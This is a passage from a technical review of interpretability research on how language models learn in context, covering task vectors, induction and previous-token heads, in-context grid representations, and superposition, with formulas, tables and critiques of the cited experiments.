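A stricter version of Hapax comes closer to testing that. It also skips tokens that complete a pair similar to an earlier one, such as a pair that differs only in whether "National" has a space before it. This removed 52.5 per cent of the training data from the loss. Average accuracy on abstractive tasks dropped to 10.9 per cent, which may be because the model had so much less training. Yet accuracy rose on translation, from an average of 4.3 per cent in the ordinary model to 7.9 per cent, and on antonyms, from 0.7 to 7.3 per cent. These two tasks therefore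 probably don't depend on matching tokens with similar input vectors, and the model may be using similarities of meaning that only emerge in later layers.

The experiment provides limited evidence about meaning because the scores were low. Translation and synonyms are among the tasks that depend most on concept heads, and at this size both models usually failed at them. With 2.8 billion parameters, translation accuracy reached 9.6 per cent with ordinary training and 13.3 per cent with Hapax, so the pattern held but most answers were still wrong. The role of copying may also depend on a model's design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found that ablating many induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with a few examples more in models that gain layers during training, or run the same layers several times, than in a standard model.

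## 2025: What is lost when examples are summarized in one vector

Although the Hapax models of Şahin and colleagues were poor at copying, they learned from examples to name capitals and form past tenses. For tasks like these, a model may not need to go back to the individual examples and could instead rely on a task vector, a summary that may keep the rule but drop the example pairs.

Researchers have tested these summaries since 2023 by moving them from one prompt to another. In 2025, two papers from Ohio State University described where in a model the summary forms and which tasks it doesn't work for.

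### Extracting and inserting a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". Their procedure has four steps:

1. Replace the query "Corn" with a dummy query such as "Plum", so that the vector can't already contain the answer for corn.
2. Run the model on this prompt and record the residual stream at the final arrow after a chosen layer.
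3. Run the model again on "Corn →" alone, without any examples.
4. When the second run reaches the chosen layer, overwrite the vector at the arrow with the recorded one and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "Yellow", the recorded vector must have carried the task, because the second prompt contains no examples. Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The inserted vector preserved about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in view. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10 to 20 per cent.

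Task vectors from different sets of examples for the same task were closer together than vectors from different tasks. When the researchers converted the vector for naming capitals directly into word scores, "capital" and "cities" were among the top ten words, although the prompt contained neither. The vector therefore represents something general about the task. But closeness alone doesn't show that the vector has lost the examples, since small differences between vectors could still reveal which ones the prompt contained.

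### Compression and expansion across layers

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured how the task vector develops from layer to layer. For each task they built 100 prompts with 15 examples each, and recorded the vector at the last arrow in every layer. For two tasks, their measure is

ratio = (V₁ + V₂) / (2D²)

V₁ and V₂ are the average squared distances of each task's vectors from that task's mean, and D is the distance between the two means. A low ratio means that prompts for the same task give similar vectors and prompts for different tasks give different ones.

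Five of the tasks turned a letter into another, such as its capital or the next letter in the alphabet. The other five took a list and returned, for example, its first item or its length. In every model tested, the ratio fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. The models included Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder, as well as Mamba, which doesn't use attention. The pattern appeared gradually during training and was absent in a model with random weights.

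The layer with the lowest ratio was also the best layer for extracting a task vector. Before that layer, applying the model's output map to the vector at the arrow produced few correct answers. After it, accuracy rose quickly, while task vectors extracted from these later layers became less effective. Jiang and colleagues conclude that early layers compress the examples into a task representation and that later layers expand it by applying it to the query.

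Among Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, larger models had a lower minimum ratio and did better at the tasks. Adding examples also lowered the ratio and improved accuracy. Doubling the number of examples roughly halved the variance within each task.

A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost, because the ratio also falls when the task means move further apart. Suppose V₁ and V₂ are both 4 and D² is 8, so the ratio is 0.5. If the distance between the two means doubles, D² becomes 32 and the ratio falls to 0.125, even though the vectors within each task vary as much as before. The correlation with accuracy therefore doesn't show that models improve by discarding information about their examples.

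In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues averaged the vectors from many prompts for the same task, which removes most of what is specific to any one prompt. Inserting the average worked better than inserting the individual vectors. This result comes closer to showing that the details of the examples are unnecessary.

Accuracy also hardly changed when up to 40 per cent of the pairs in a prompt were wrong, but it fell quickly beyond that, as the vectors for different tasks began to overlap. Ignoring a few odd pairs is useful if they are mistakes but not if they are deliberate exceptions. Accuracy on the general task doesn't show whether a model could still report an exception.

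### A task vector as one blended example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single example made from a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. For the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night", this single example would pair a blend of hot, up and day with a blend of cold, down and night.

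The argument starts from a simplified attention layer without a softmax. If the prompt pairs inputs xᵢ with answers yᵢ, such a layer can predict the answer for a query x as follows, apart from a scaling constant:

prediction = Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x) = Wx, where W = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

Each answer counts in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query. The rank of the matrix W is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. With n examples, the rank can be as high as n.

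Now replace the examples with one blend, using weights βᵢ. Its input is x̄ = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ and its answer is ȳ = Σᵢ βᵢyᵢ. The sum has only one term left:

prediction = ȳ (x̄ · x)

The dot product is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of ȳ. The matrix ȳx̄ᵀ has rank one. Changing the query can rescale the output or reverse its sign, but can't otherwise change its direction.

A swap shows what this costs. Let the examples be a → b and b → a, where a and b are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. With the two examples kept separate, the query a gives

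b(a · a) + a(b · a) = b

which is correct. If the two examples are blended with equal weights, both the input and the answer become a + b, and the same query gives

(a + b)((a + b) · a) = a + b

The two possible answers have equal scores, so the model can't choose between them. The same happens with the query b. Weighting the first example 0.7 and the second 0.3 breaks the tie, but the answer b then scores higher for both queries, which is correct for the query a but wrong for the query b.

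Dong and colleagues proved that a rank-one matrix can send x to y and y back to x only if y equals x or −x. This rules out exact swaps, but a model only needs to give the right answer the highest score. With weights of 1 and −1, the blend sends a to b − a and b to a − b, so the right answer scores highest both times. This works for one pair but not for a whole alphabet, because all the outputs lie along a single line and at most two different answers can score highest.

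Two other results support the conjecture. In small transformers trained on linear regression, an inserted task vector worked about as well as one ordinary example. In a large language model, Dong and colleagues altered the examples one at a time and found that later examples affected the task vector more, much as their theory predicted. Jiang and colleagues also found that a wrong example did more damage near the end of the prompt. The 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes the vector more loosely, as an example distilled from the originals.

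### Tasks that run in both directions

To test the prediction in Llama-7B, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their opposites. For example, in the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model must switch the case of each letter, so the answer is "d". The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with ten examples in the prompt and then with only the task vector.

| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both directions mixed |
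|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English to French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| English to Italian | 84 / 78 | 82 / 74 | 70 / 47 |
| English to Spanish | 92 / 88 | 89 / 75 | 64 / 43 |
| Go to going | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Go to went | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
| Dog to dogs | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

With only the vector, the model did well on most tasks in either direction, but much worse when the prompt mixed the two directions. The letter task shows this most clearly, because the model made no mistakes when it could see the examples. With only the vector, it chose the right letter but often in the wrong case. The vector kept the relation between the uppercase and lowercase forms of a letter, but lost the distinction between examples that changed lowercase to uppercase and examples that did the reverse.

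The other tasks are harder to interpret. The mixture lowered accuracy on past tenses from 98 to 52 per cent even with the examples in the prompt, so the summary was not the only source of error.

The two exceptions were copying, where the vector scored 98 per cent, and antonyms, where it scored 73 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the examples. Dong and colleagues link these tasks to the two cases that their theorem allows, y = x and y = −x. A simpler explanation for antonyms is that "give the opposite" is a single instruction that works for both "happy" and "sad", so the vector does not need to record a direction.

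The forward tasks show that the rank-one theory is too strict for a real model. A rank-one map alone could not turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, yet the model did so with 91 per cent accuracy when the vector was inserted. The model must already have learned to capitalize letters, and the task vector selects this ability more than it supplies it. The model may fail on mixed letters because it has no single ability for switching case that one vector could select.

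If one blended example is too little, several should work better. Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama-13B with prompts that contained a few examples, inserting a different task vector at every arrow instead of only the last. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy on the mixed tasks was 67.2 per cent without an inserted vector, 70.4 per cent with one and 72.5 per cent with five. The gain from the extra vectors is small, and it may come from the extra examples used to make them, since each vector came from a separate prompt. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) also concludes that models spread their knowledge of a task over several vectors.

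### What a model can still look up

The inserted vector caused these failures. With the examples in the prompt, the same model switched the case of every letter correctly. It could attend to individual examples, which showed, for instance, that small letters had capitals as answers. Summarizing the examples is therefore one of several mechanisms, alongside copying heads and the retrieval of individual items from the prompt.

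Another test by Hendel and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They left the examples for one task in the prompt but overwrote the vector at the final arrow with one from a different task. The later layers could still attend to the examples, but the model mostly performed the task from the vector. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a capitalizing task, the model capitalized the letter 77 per cent of the time. When the examples showed past tenses and the vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, it gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

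The two results are compatible because the replacement vector, taken from a prompt with a dummy query, lacks information that the original vector can contain. The model normally computes the vector at the last arrow from a prompt with the real query, so its early layers can look up the examples relevant to that query and add what they find. The test shows that the later layers rarely go back to the examples on these simple tasks, but it doesn't show that the early layers use the examples only to form a general rule.

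The extraction method also loses useful information. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained task vectors directly instead of recording them from a prompt. The trained vectors were more accurate and worked at any layer or position. One vector can hold more useful information about a task than researchers usually extract, though a model may not put all of it into one vector when it reads a prompt.

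### Encoding a task and decoding it

A summary can also fail because the model does not identify which task the examples illustrate. *Emergence of Abstractions* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides in-context learning into two stages, concept encoding and concept decoding. The model first represents the task in a way that distinguishes it from other tasks, then uses that representation to choose a method for answering the query.

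The experiments used two groups of tasks. Inputs within each group were similar, so the model had to identify each task from its examples. In one group, the model had to find the first word of a certain kind in a sentence, such as the first noun or the first adjective. In the other, it had to combine two five-digit binary numbers with a hidden logical operation, such as AND or XOR. Each group also had a control task with random answers, from which the model could learn nothing.

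To measure the encoding, Han and colleagues took the vector just before the answer, found its ten nearest neighbours among vectors from other prompts, and guessed the task by majority vote. In Llama-3.1-8B, the guesses were most accurate in the middle layers and improved as the prompt gained examples.

The model generally did better on tasks that were easier to identify from their vectors. The same held in a larger Llama model and three Gemma 2 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for adjectives, prepositions, XOR and XNOR overlapped heavily with those for random answers, and accuracy on these tasks was generally low. Han and colleagues suggest that nouns and AND are easier because they were more common in the model's training data.

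The researchers also changed the encoding to test whether this affected accuracy. On the word tasks, replacing a layer's output with the average for the correct task improved accuracy by about 14 per cent, while replacing it with the average for random answers reduced accuracy by about 15 per cent. On the binary tasks, the first replacement improved accuracy by about 2 per cent and the second reduced it by about 6 per cent. The replacements affected accuracy more on tasks that already had a distinct cluster. When a task overlaps with random answers, its average may contain little that later layers can use.

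In a further experiment, the researchers trained either the first ten or the last ten layers on the tasks. Training the first ten made the tasks much easier to tell apart, while training the last ten made little difference. With four examples in the prompt, training the first ten layers outperformed training the last ten by about 37 per cent on the word tasks and 24 per cent on the binary ones. This supports the idea that poor encoding limits accuracy, although training early layers may also help in other ways.

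The two stages were closely linked in a small transformer that Han and colleagues trained from scratch on four types of regression problem, each of which depended on a different 4 of 16 input numbers. At one point in training, the model had separated one type from the other three, and it used one method for that type and another for the rest. By the end, it had separated all four and had a method for each.

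When task types shared some of their input numbers, the model never fully separated the overlapping types. Here the claimed blurring occurs at the level of whole tasks. Similar tasks get similar representations, which may let a model reuse what it learned about one task for another, but may also make it apply the wrong task.

In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) likewise explain classification accuracy by two properties, one of which is how separable the vectors for different queries are.

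### Summaries that depend on the query

A fixed task vector makes the same change to the model for every query, but real examples can affect different queries differently. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, therefore replaced the fixed vector with

v = Wh

h is the model's final-layer vector for a query without examples, and W is a matrix. To find W, the researchers ran 256 queries with and without the examples and fitted W to predict the difference the examples made. They aimed to reproduce the probabilities the model gives with the examples, including its uncertainty, and not just its most likely answer.

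The table shows average accuracy on eight text-classification tasks, in per cent.

| Model | No examples | Fixed task vector | Query-dependent map | 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 59.2 | 69.4 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 70.8 | 75.5 | 82.7 |

The map closed about three quarters of the gap between the fixed vector and the full examples in Llama-2-13B, and about two fifths of it in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the loss therefore comes from using one vector for every query. But the map is also a far larger summary, with about 17 million numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 4,096 in a task vector. Its rank can reach 256, the number of queries used to fit it, so the rank-one argument doesn't apply.

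A summary can also transfer one model's strengths and weaknesses to another. When Kwon and colleagues adapted a map from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters for one with 7 billion, the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 73.6 to 80.0 per cent, almost as high as its accuracy with the examples in its prompt. The transferred map reduced accuracy on the one dataset where the larger model did much worse than the smaller one with examples.

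Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, looked at what the examples do inside each attention head. Their effect on a head's output u can be written exactly as

u = wu′ + b

where u′ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the examples, w is the share of attention that remains on the other tokens, and b is what the head copies from the examples. If a head gives 70 per cent of its attention to the examples, w is 0.3.

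Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over several queries and applied the averages, which they call a task operator, to new queries given without examples. They did this in every layer, at the tokens of the query, the answer and the fixed text around them. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

| Task | Eight examples | Task vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to upper case | 100 | 94.5 | 100 |
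| Translation | 68.8 | 49.2 | 67.2 |
| Reverse a sequence | 67.2 | 9.4 | 60.2 |
| Remove duplicates | 76.6 | 9.4 | 65.6 |

The task vector almost failed on the last two tasks, mostly because it acted at too few positions. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the task operator reversed 39 per cent of sequences correctly when it acted at all the positions, but only 8 per cent when it acted just at the fixed text. The operator's averages are the same for every new query, so they can't supply an example chosen to suit it. The model therefore didn't need to look up particular examples for these tasks. The tests didn't include tasks that mix two directions, where the model may need the individual examples more.

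How much a summary loses also depends on the task. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of rolls from biased dice. The order of the rolls doesn't help predict the next one, so a model can discard it without making its predictions worse. For dice from its training set, the model's internal vector was close to a mix of the task vectors for those dice, each weighted by approximately the probability of that die given the rolls so far. For new dice, the model used directions almost at right angles to these task vectors, but only if it had trained on a wide enough variety of dice.

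In the counterexample, each sequence contains a string of balanced brackets, which appear in order but at random positions among random tokens. No fixed number of recent tokens is enough to summarize the brackets so far. Here, the model's vectors did not settle into a stable summary of the task, and the usual methods for finding task vectors failed.

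## 2025 to 2026: Whether the geometry formed by a prompt does any work

A task vector represents what a prompt asks for. A prompt can also change how a model represents individual words, so that two unrelated words end up with similar vectors. If the model's answers depend on this similarity, a prompt could create new generalizations, and new confusions between words that pretraining kept apart. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the main test case, a simple word game.

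### Words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, arranged 16 unrelated words on a 4 by 4 grid and took a random walk across it, moving at each step to a word directly above, below or beside the current one. One walk begins "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Llama-3.1-8B was given up to about 1,400 words from a walk, with no description of the grid, and had to predict the next one. Accuracy was measured as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours. Words have three neighbours on average, so guessing at random among the 16 would score about 19 per cent.

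To see how the model represented the words, Park and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over the latest 50 tokens. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the averages varied most, and plotted the averages along them. When the walk was long enough, the plot for layer 26 of 32 looked like the grid.

They also measured the fit with the Dirichlet energy,

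E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|², summed over neighbouring words i and j

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. For three words in a row, placing them at 0, 1 and 2 on a line gives an energy of 1 + 1 = 2, while placing them at 0, 2 and 1 gives 4 + 1 = 5.

The energy reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure of the grid, and that the new arrangement then lets it predict valid steps. They rejected the explanation that the model copies neighbours it has already seen together, because accuracy didn't follow the curve for a model with perfect recall after one or two sightings. But a copying circuit that improves gradually with repetition wouldn't follow that curve either.

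A small causal test shifted the last word's vector along the first two components to another word's position. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the shift and 16 per cent with a random shift. The paper describes the causal link as strong but incomplete.

### A grid from mixing

Arditi (2026) offered a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post for the ICLR 2026 blog track. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so once "apple bird" has appeared, a circuit can predict "bird" after the next "apple" without any information about the grid.

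Arditi tested this by ablating heads in the same model. The table gives approximate accuracy in per cent.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| 32 random heads | 85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30 |

Removing the top 32 previous-token heads erased the grid from the map, but removing the top 32 induction heads did not. The grid can therefore remain even when accuracy falls by more than half.

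The proposed reason is that previous-token heads add a little of each neighbour to a word's average vector, because the preceding word in a walk is always a neighbour. To check whether this was enough to produce the map, Arditi gave 16 words random vectors of 4,096 numbers and mixed each one once with its neighbours:

new eᵢ = eᵢ + the average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i

The original vectors formed a shapeless cloud on the map, but the mixed ones formed a clear grid.

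Random vectors with this many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, which makes the cosines easy to calculate. After mixing, the cosine is 0.4 between two adjacent words in the middle of the grid, which have four neighbours each. It is 0.1 between two middle words that are diagonal to each other, and about zero between words three or more steps apart. Similarity falls with distance on the grid, even though nothing has used the grid to make predictions.

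Park and colleagues proved that vectors with minimal energy produce this kind of map, as long as they don't all collapse together. Their theorem holds no matter what process lowers the energy, so it is equally compatible with mixing and a search for structure.

### Why closeness can mislead

If Arditi is right, previous-token heads contribute to both the map and the accuracy. They write the traces that induction heads use, and the same traces pull the neighbours' average vectors together. The map and the accuracy would then improve together even if neither affected the other. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 on a 6 by 6 grid between the model's scores for neighbours and how much the path through its successive vectors straightened. Both grow with the length of the walk, so the correlation doesn't show that one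 causes the other.

Arditi found that a word's individual vectors formed separate clusters depending on the preceding word, and that each cluster lay between the averages for the two words. The vectors therefore contain information about both words, and a word has a single place on the map only because the researchers averaged its vectors.

On this grid, confusing a word with its neighbours would lower accuracy. Apple and bird are neighbours, so their average vectors are similar, but two neighbours on a square grid never have a neighbour in common. A model that confused apple with bird might predict milk, which is next to bird but not apple. An accuracy of 90 per cent means the model mostly distinguished between close words.

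The most visible directions may not be the ones that matter, either. When Park and colleagues rearranged the days of the week around a ring, the first two principal components still showed the usual order. The new order appeared only in the third and fourth, but with enough examples the model's predictions followed it.

Arditi's account has gaps too. The toy model adds the whole preceding vector, whereas a real head passes on only part of it, and a real model has many heads and layers. Mixing also doesn't explain why the grid appears so late. Previous-token heads work from the start of the walk, and Park and colleagues averaged over the same number of tokens early and late, so their averaging can't explain the delay either. Arditi suggests that the theory of repeated mixing across layers and context in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) may explain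 the delay.

### Removing the grid, or replacing it

Removing the directions that contain the grid is a more direct test. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed three such directions, which were shared by ten walks on the same layout. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7 per cent. Ablating the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28 per cent, and removing the directions as well reduced it to 20 per cent, close to chance. Ransome concluded that the geometry is part of how these heads help, not a byproduct.

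The random directions are a weak control, though. Three random directions out of 4,096 account for almost none of the differences between the words, whereas Ransome chose three that account for much of them. Removing Ransome's directions erases part of what identifies each word as well as the pattern of distances, and either loss could lower accuracy. A better control would remove other directions along which the words differ just as much.

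Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, compared walks on a grid with walks on a ring. They took the vector at the last word of a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. On a scale from 0 (the model's preference under the ring prompt) to 1 (its preference under the grid prompt), the result was 0.60 after layer 16 and 0.99 after layer 30. In late layers, the insertion also shifted the model's predictions towards grid neighbours that had never appeared next to that word in the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against pure copying. But the vector could simply contain answers that induction heads had already copied from the grid prompt, a 1,400-word walk that crosses each of the grid's 24 links nearly 60 times on average.

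They also added the average difference between grid and ring prompts to the representation of every word. This moved predictions 45 per cent of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The model therefore uses some information about which graph the prompt is based on. The result doesn't show whether it uses the distances between words, because adding the same vector to every word leaves those distances unchanged. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph work together. Their data also show that the two measures of geometry can give conflicting results, since the ring's energy rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, instead of falling as the ring became visible on the map.

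### Geometry that a model doesn't use

A model that has learned the grid should be able to use it for other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if researchers can read it from the model but it has no causal effect on the response. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and lines of words.

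In the first test, the models usually predicted a valid neighbour directly after the walk but struggled to do so at the start of a reply, a few formatting tokens later. Their vectors matched the layout about equally well in both cases. An induction circuit would also struggle at the start of a reply, because the formatting tokens separate the prediction from the word it needs to match.

In the second test, the walk came before a few examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it. On the 4 by 4 grid, the models were right about 40 per cent of the time, not far above guessing. The six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so a random choice among the remaining three would be right a third of the time. Some models scored above 75 per cent when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so those models could learn the rule itself.

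The words' vectors also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Mixing would explain this, since the token before a word in an example is usually no longer its neighbour on the grid. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better on lines but still badly on grids. These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

Some changes that a prompt makes do affect the model's output. Arditi points to *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025), which showed that examples in a prompt can override a word's meaning and affect how the model responds. *Context Is King* (2026) likewise found that the geometry of concepts changes to fit the prompt when the two conflict. The grid results may therefore be weak evidence about prompts that redefine a word, because a model can continue a walk by copying alone.

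### Decoding across conditions

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested 11 open Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on a task in which copying the last answer can fail. Each prompt records a game in which a player sees one of four nonsense words, answers left or right, and wins $25 or $5 for a correct answer. Occasionally, and without warning, every correct answer switches sides. A player who learns each word separately has to relearn all four, but one who has worked out that there are two sets of rules can switch every answer after a single mistake. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model beat chance on the next word it had not yet seen under the changed rules.

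They then tested whether a probe could identify from the model's vectors which set of rules applied. They used cross-condition decoding, which, unlike the usual method, tests a probe on kinds of trial it wasn't trained on. Each set of rules has four kinds of trial, such as a left answer that wins $25. The probe was trained on three kinds from each set and tested on the remaining kind from each. It scores well above the chance level of 0.5 only if the difference between the two sets of rules points in a similar direction whatever the answer and the reward.

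| Decoding which rules apply | Sessions with inference | Sessions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, after the word appears | 0.861 | 0.728 |
| Cross-condition, after the word appears | 0.666 | 0.576 |
| Cross-condition, before the word appears | 0.911 | 0.884 |

In sessions without inference, the vectors contained a fair amount of information about the rules, but once the word appeared, this information barely carried over to new conditions. Before the word appeared, cross-condition decoding worked well in both kinds of session. A model can therefore have a well-organized representation of the rules and still not apply it to the next word.

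Larger models showed inference more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between size and the share of sessions with inference. After the word appeared, size correlated less strongly with the geometry, and not significantly, at 0.49 for cross-condition decoding (P = 0.12) and 0.40 for how parallel the directions were (P = 0.23). With only 11 models, these tests could easily miss a real trend. The comparison in the table also pools sessions from different models, so part of the difference between successful and unsuccessful sessions may come from differences between models.

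Zeng and Wang also intervened by training models to make the directions more parallel, without training them to predict answers. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent. Training only the top third of layers this way improved accuracy on the first new word by about 21 points, while training only the bottom third improved it by about 5 points, which was not significant. This intervention gives stronger evidence than a correlation would that geometry helps a model generalize. However, the training used the true rules, answer and reward for every trial, so the models may have become better at recognizing which rules applied as well as at arranging what they already recognized. Training on the same labels without making the directions parallel would help separate these two effects.

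### What an intervention would have to show

*On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) warns that finding a shape in a model's vectors, like finding information with a probe, doesn't show that the model uses it. In its experiments, intervening on particular components changed single operations but didn't preserve the overall shape.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides stronger evidence that geometry matters. It moved vectors along the curved surface they lie on and found that distances along the surface matched differences between the model's output probabilities, even in tasks defined only in the prompt. This result links a vector's position to the model's answer, but the paper doesn't test whether one item's answer spreads to another because their vectors are close.

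To test that, an intervention has to change the distance between two items while preserving the information that identifies them, which can be checked with a probe. It also has to act where later components use the vectors. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), patching changed the model's confidence by up to 0.62 in layers 5 and 8, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 in layers 16 to 27, where the geometry was clearest.

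If closeness causes generalization, moving a new word's vector closer to a known word's should make the model apply the known word's label to the new word, even when no prompt in the experiment has paired the new word with that label. If closeness causes confusion, moving the vector for Marion towards the one for Marian should shift the model's answer about Marion from goats to bees as the distance shrinks. An equal move towards a third person in the prompt should shift the answer towards that person's animal instead. A general fall in accuracy would show only that the edit had damaged the model.

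## 2026: What pretraining discards, and when overlap helps

Moving two vectors closer together would test whether distance matters, but it wouldn't explain why training puts some vectors close together. One reason is superposition, in which features share the residual stream's limited dimensions. Work from 2026 shows that the resulting overlap can also help a model if new text resembles its training text, although researchers long treated overlap mainly as a source of noise.

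### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze many features into a few dimensions and then rebuild them. For an input x, such a network computes

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that direction, adds a bias and replaces any negative result with zero.

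Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, illustrate the geometry with the game of rock, paper, scissors. Three directions of length 1 form a triangle in a plane:

rock (½, √3/2), paper (½, −√3/2), scissors (−1, 0)

The dot product of any two of these vectors is −½, so reading one feature picks up part of another. The table gives the readings for rock, paper and scissors, in that order, with a bias of zero.

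| Features present | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rock and paper | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Rock, and paper at half strength | ¾, 0, −¾ | ¾, 0, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only rock is present, the ReLU removes the interference and rock is recovered perfectly. When paper is also present, each feature weakens the other, and paper at half strength disappears.

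Only the last row involves a loss of information, because all three features together give the same vector as none. If at least one feature is always absent, every vector corresponds to exactly one combination, and a better decoder could identify it. The errors in the second and third rows come from how the network decodes the vector.

Overlap therefore causes little error when features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, which a ReLU alone doesn't remove,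 so the network learned a negative bias to filter out small values.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses "partial representation" for a network that overlaps some features and discards others, and "full representation" for one that keeps them all. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defines superposition as lossy compression, meaning that a layer encodes more features than it could without interference. By that definition, a layer can be lossy even if an ideal decoder could recover every feature.

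Elhage and colleagues also made some features always appear together, as fur and ears might in pictures of animals. The network tended to store such features at right angles. When it had less room, it placed them side by side, and when it had even less, it merged them, keeping their sum and dropping their difference. Merging fur and ears this way could preserve the information that an animal was present, but not which feature was stronger.

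### When overlap helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, gave the same kind of network real text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The network reads word i as

reading = ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the word's direction, and fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. The sum over the other words is the interference.

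In real text, this interference often helps. Passages that mention December are more likely to mention Christmas, and the network gave the two words overlapping directions, so "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". When all twelve months appear, their contributions nearly cancel, so a list of months doesn't produce a false "Christmas".

The network depended even more on context for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. When one of these words was the only input, the network barely rebuilt it, but in ordinary passages its readings explained more than half of the variance in whether the word was present. Surrounding words improved the reading in 81 per cent of passages containing "Beatles".

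Prieto and colleagues explain why training can favour this arrangement. Filtering out interference requires a vector of length about 1 for every word, so the total squared length is about 10,000. Exploiting correlations requires a total only about equal to the number of dimensions, which was 1,000 in one of their networks. Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights, therefore favours exploiting correlations. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened with 800 but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

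To illustrate the drawback with invented numbers, suppose a word adds 0.6 to its own reading, the words that usually appear with it add a total of 0.7, and the bias subtracts 0.5.

| Word | Companions | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Usual | 0.8 |
| Present | Unrelated | 0.1 |
| Absent | Usual | 0.2 |

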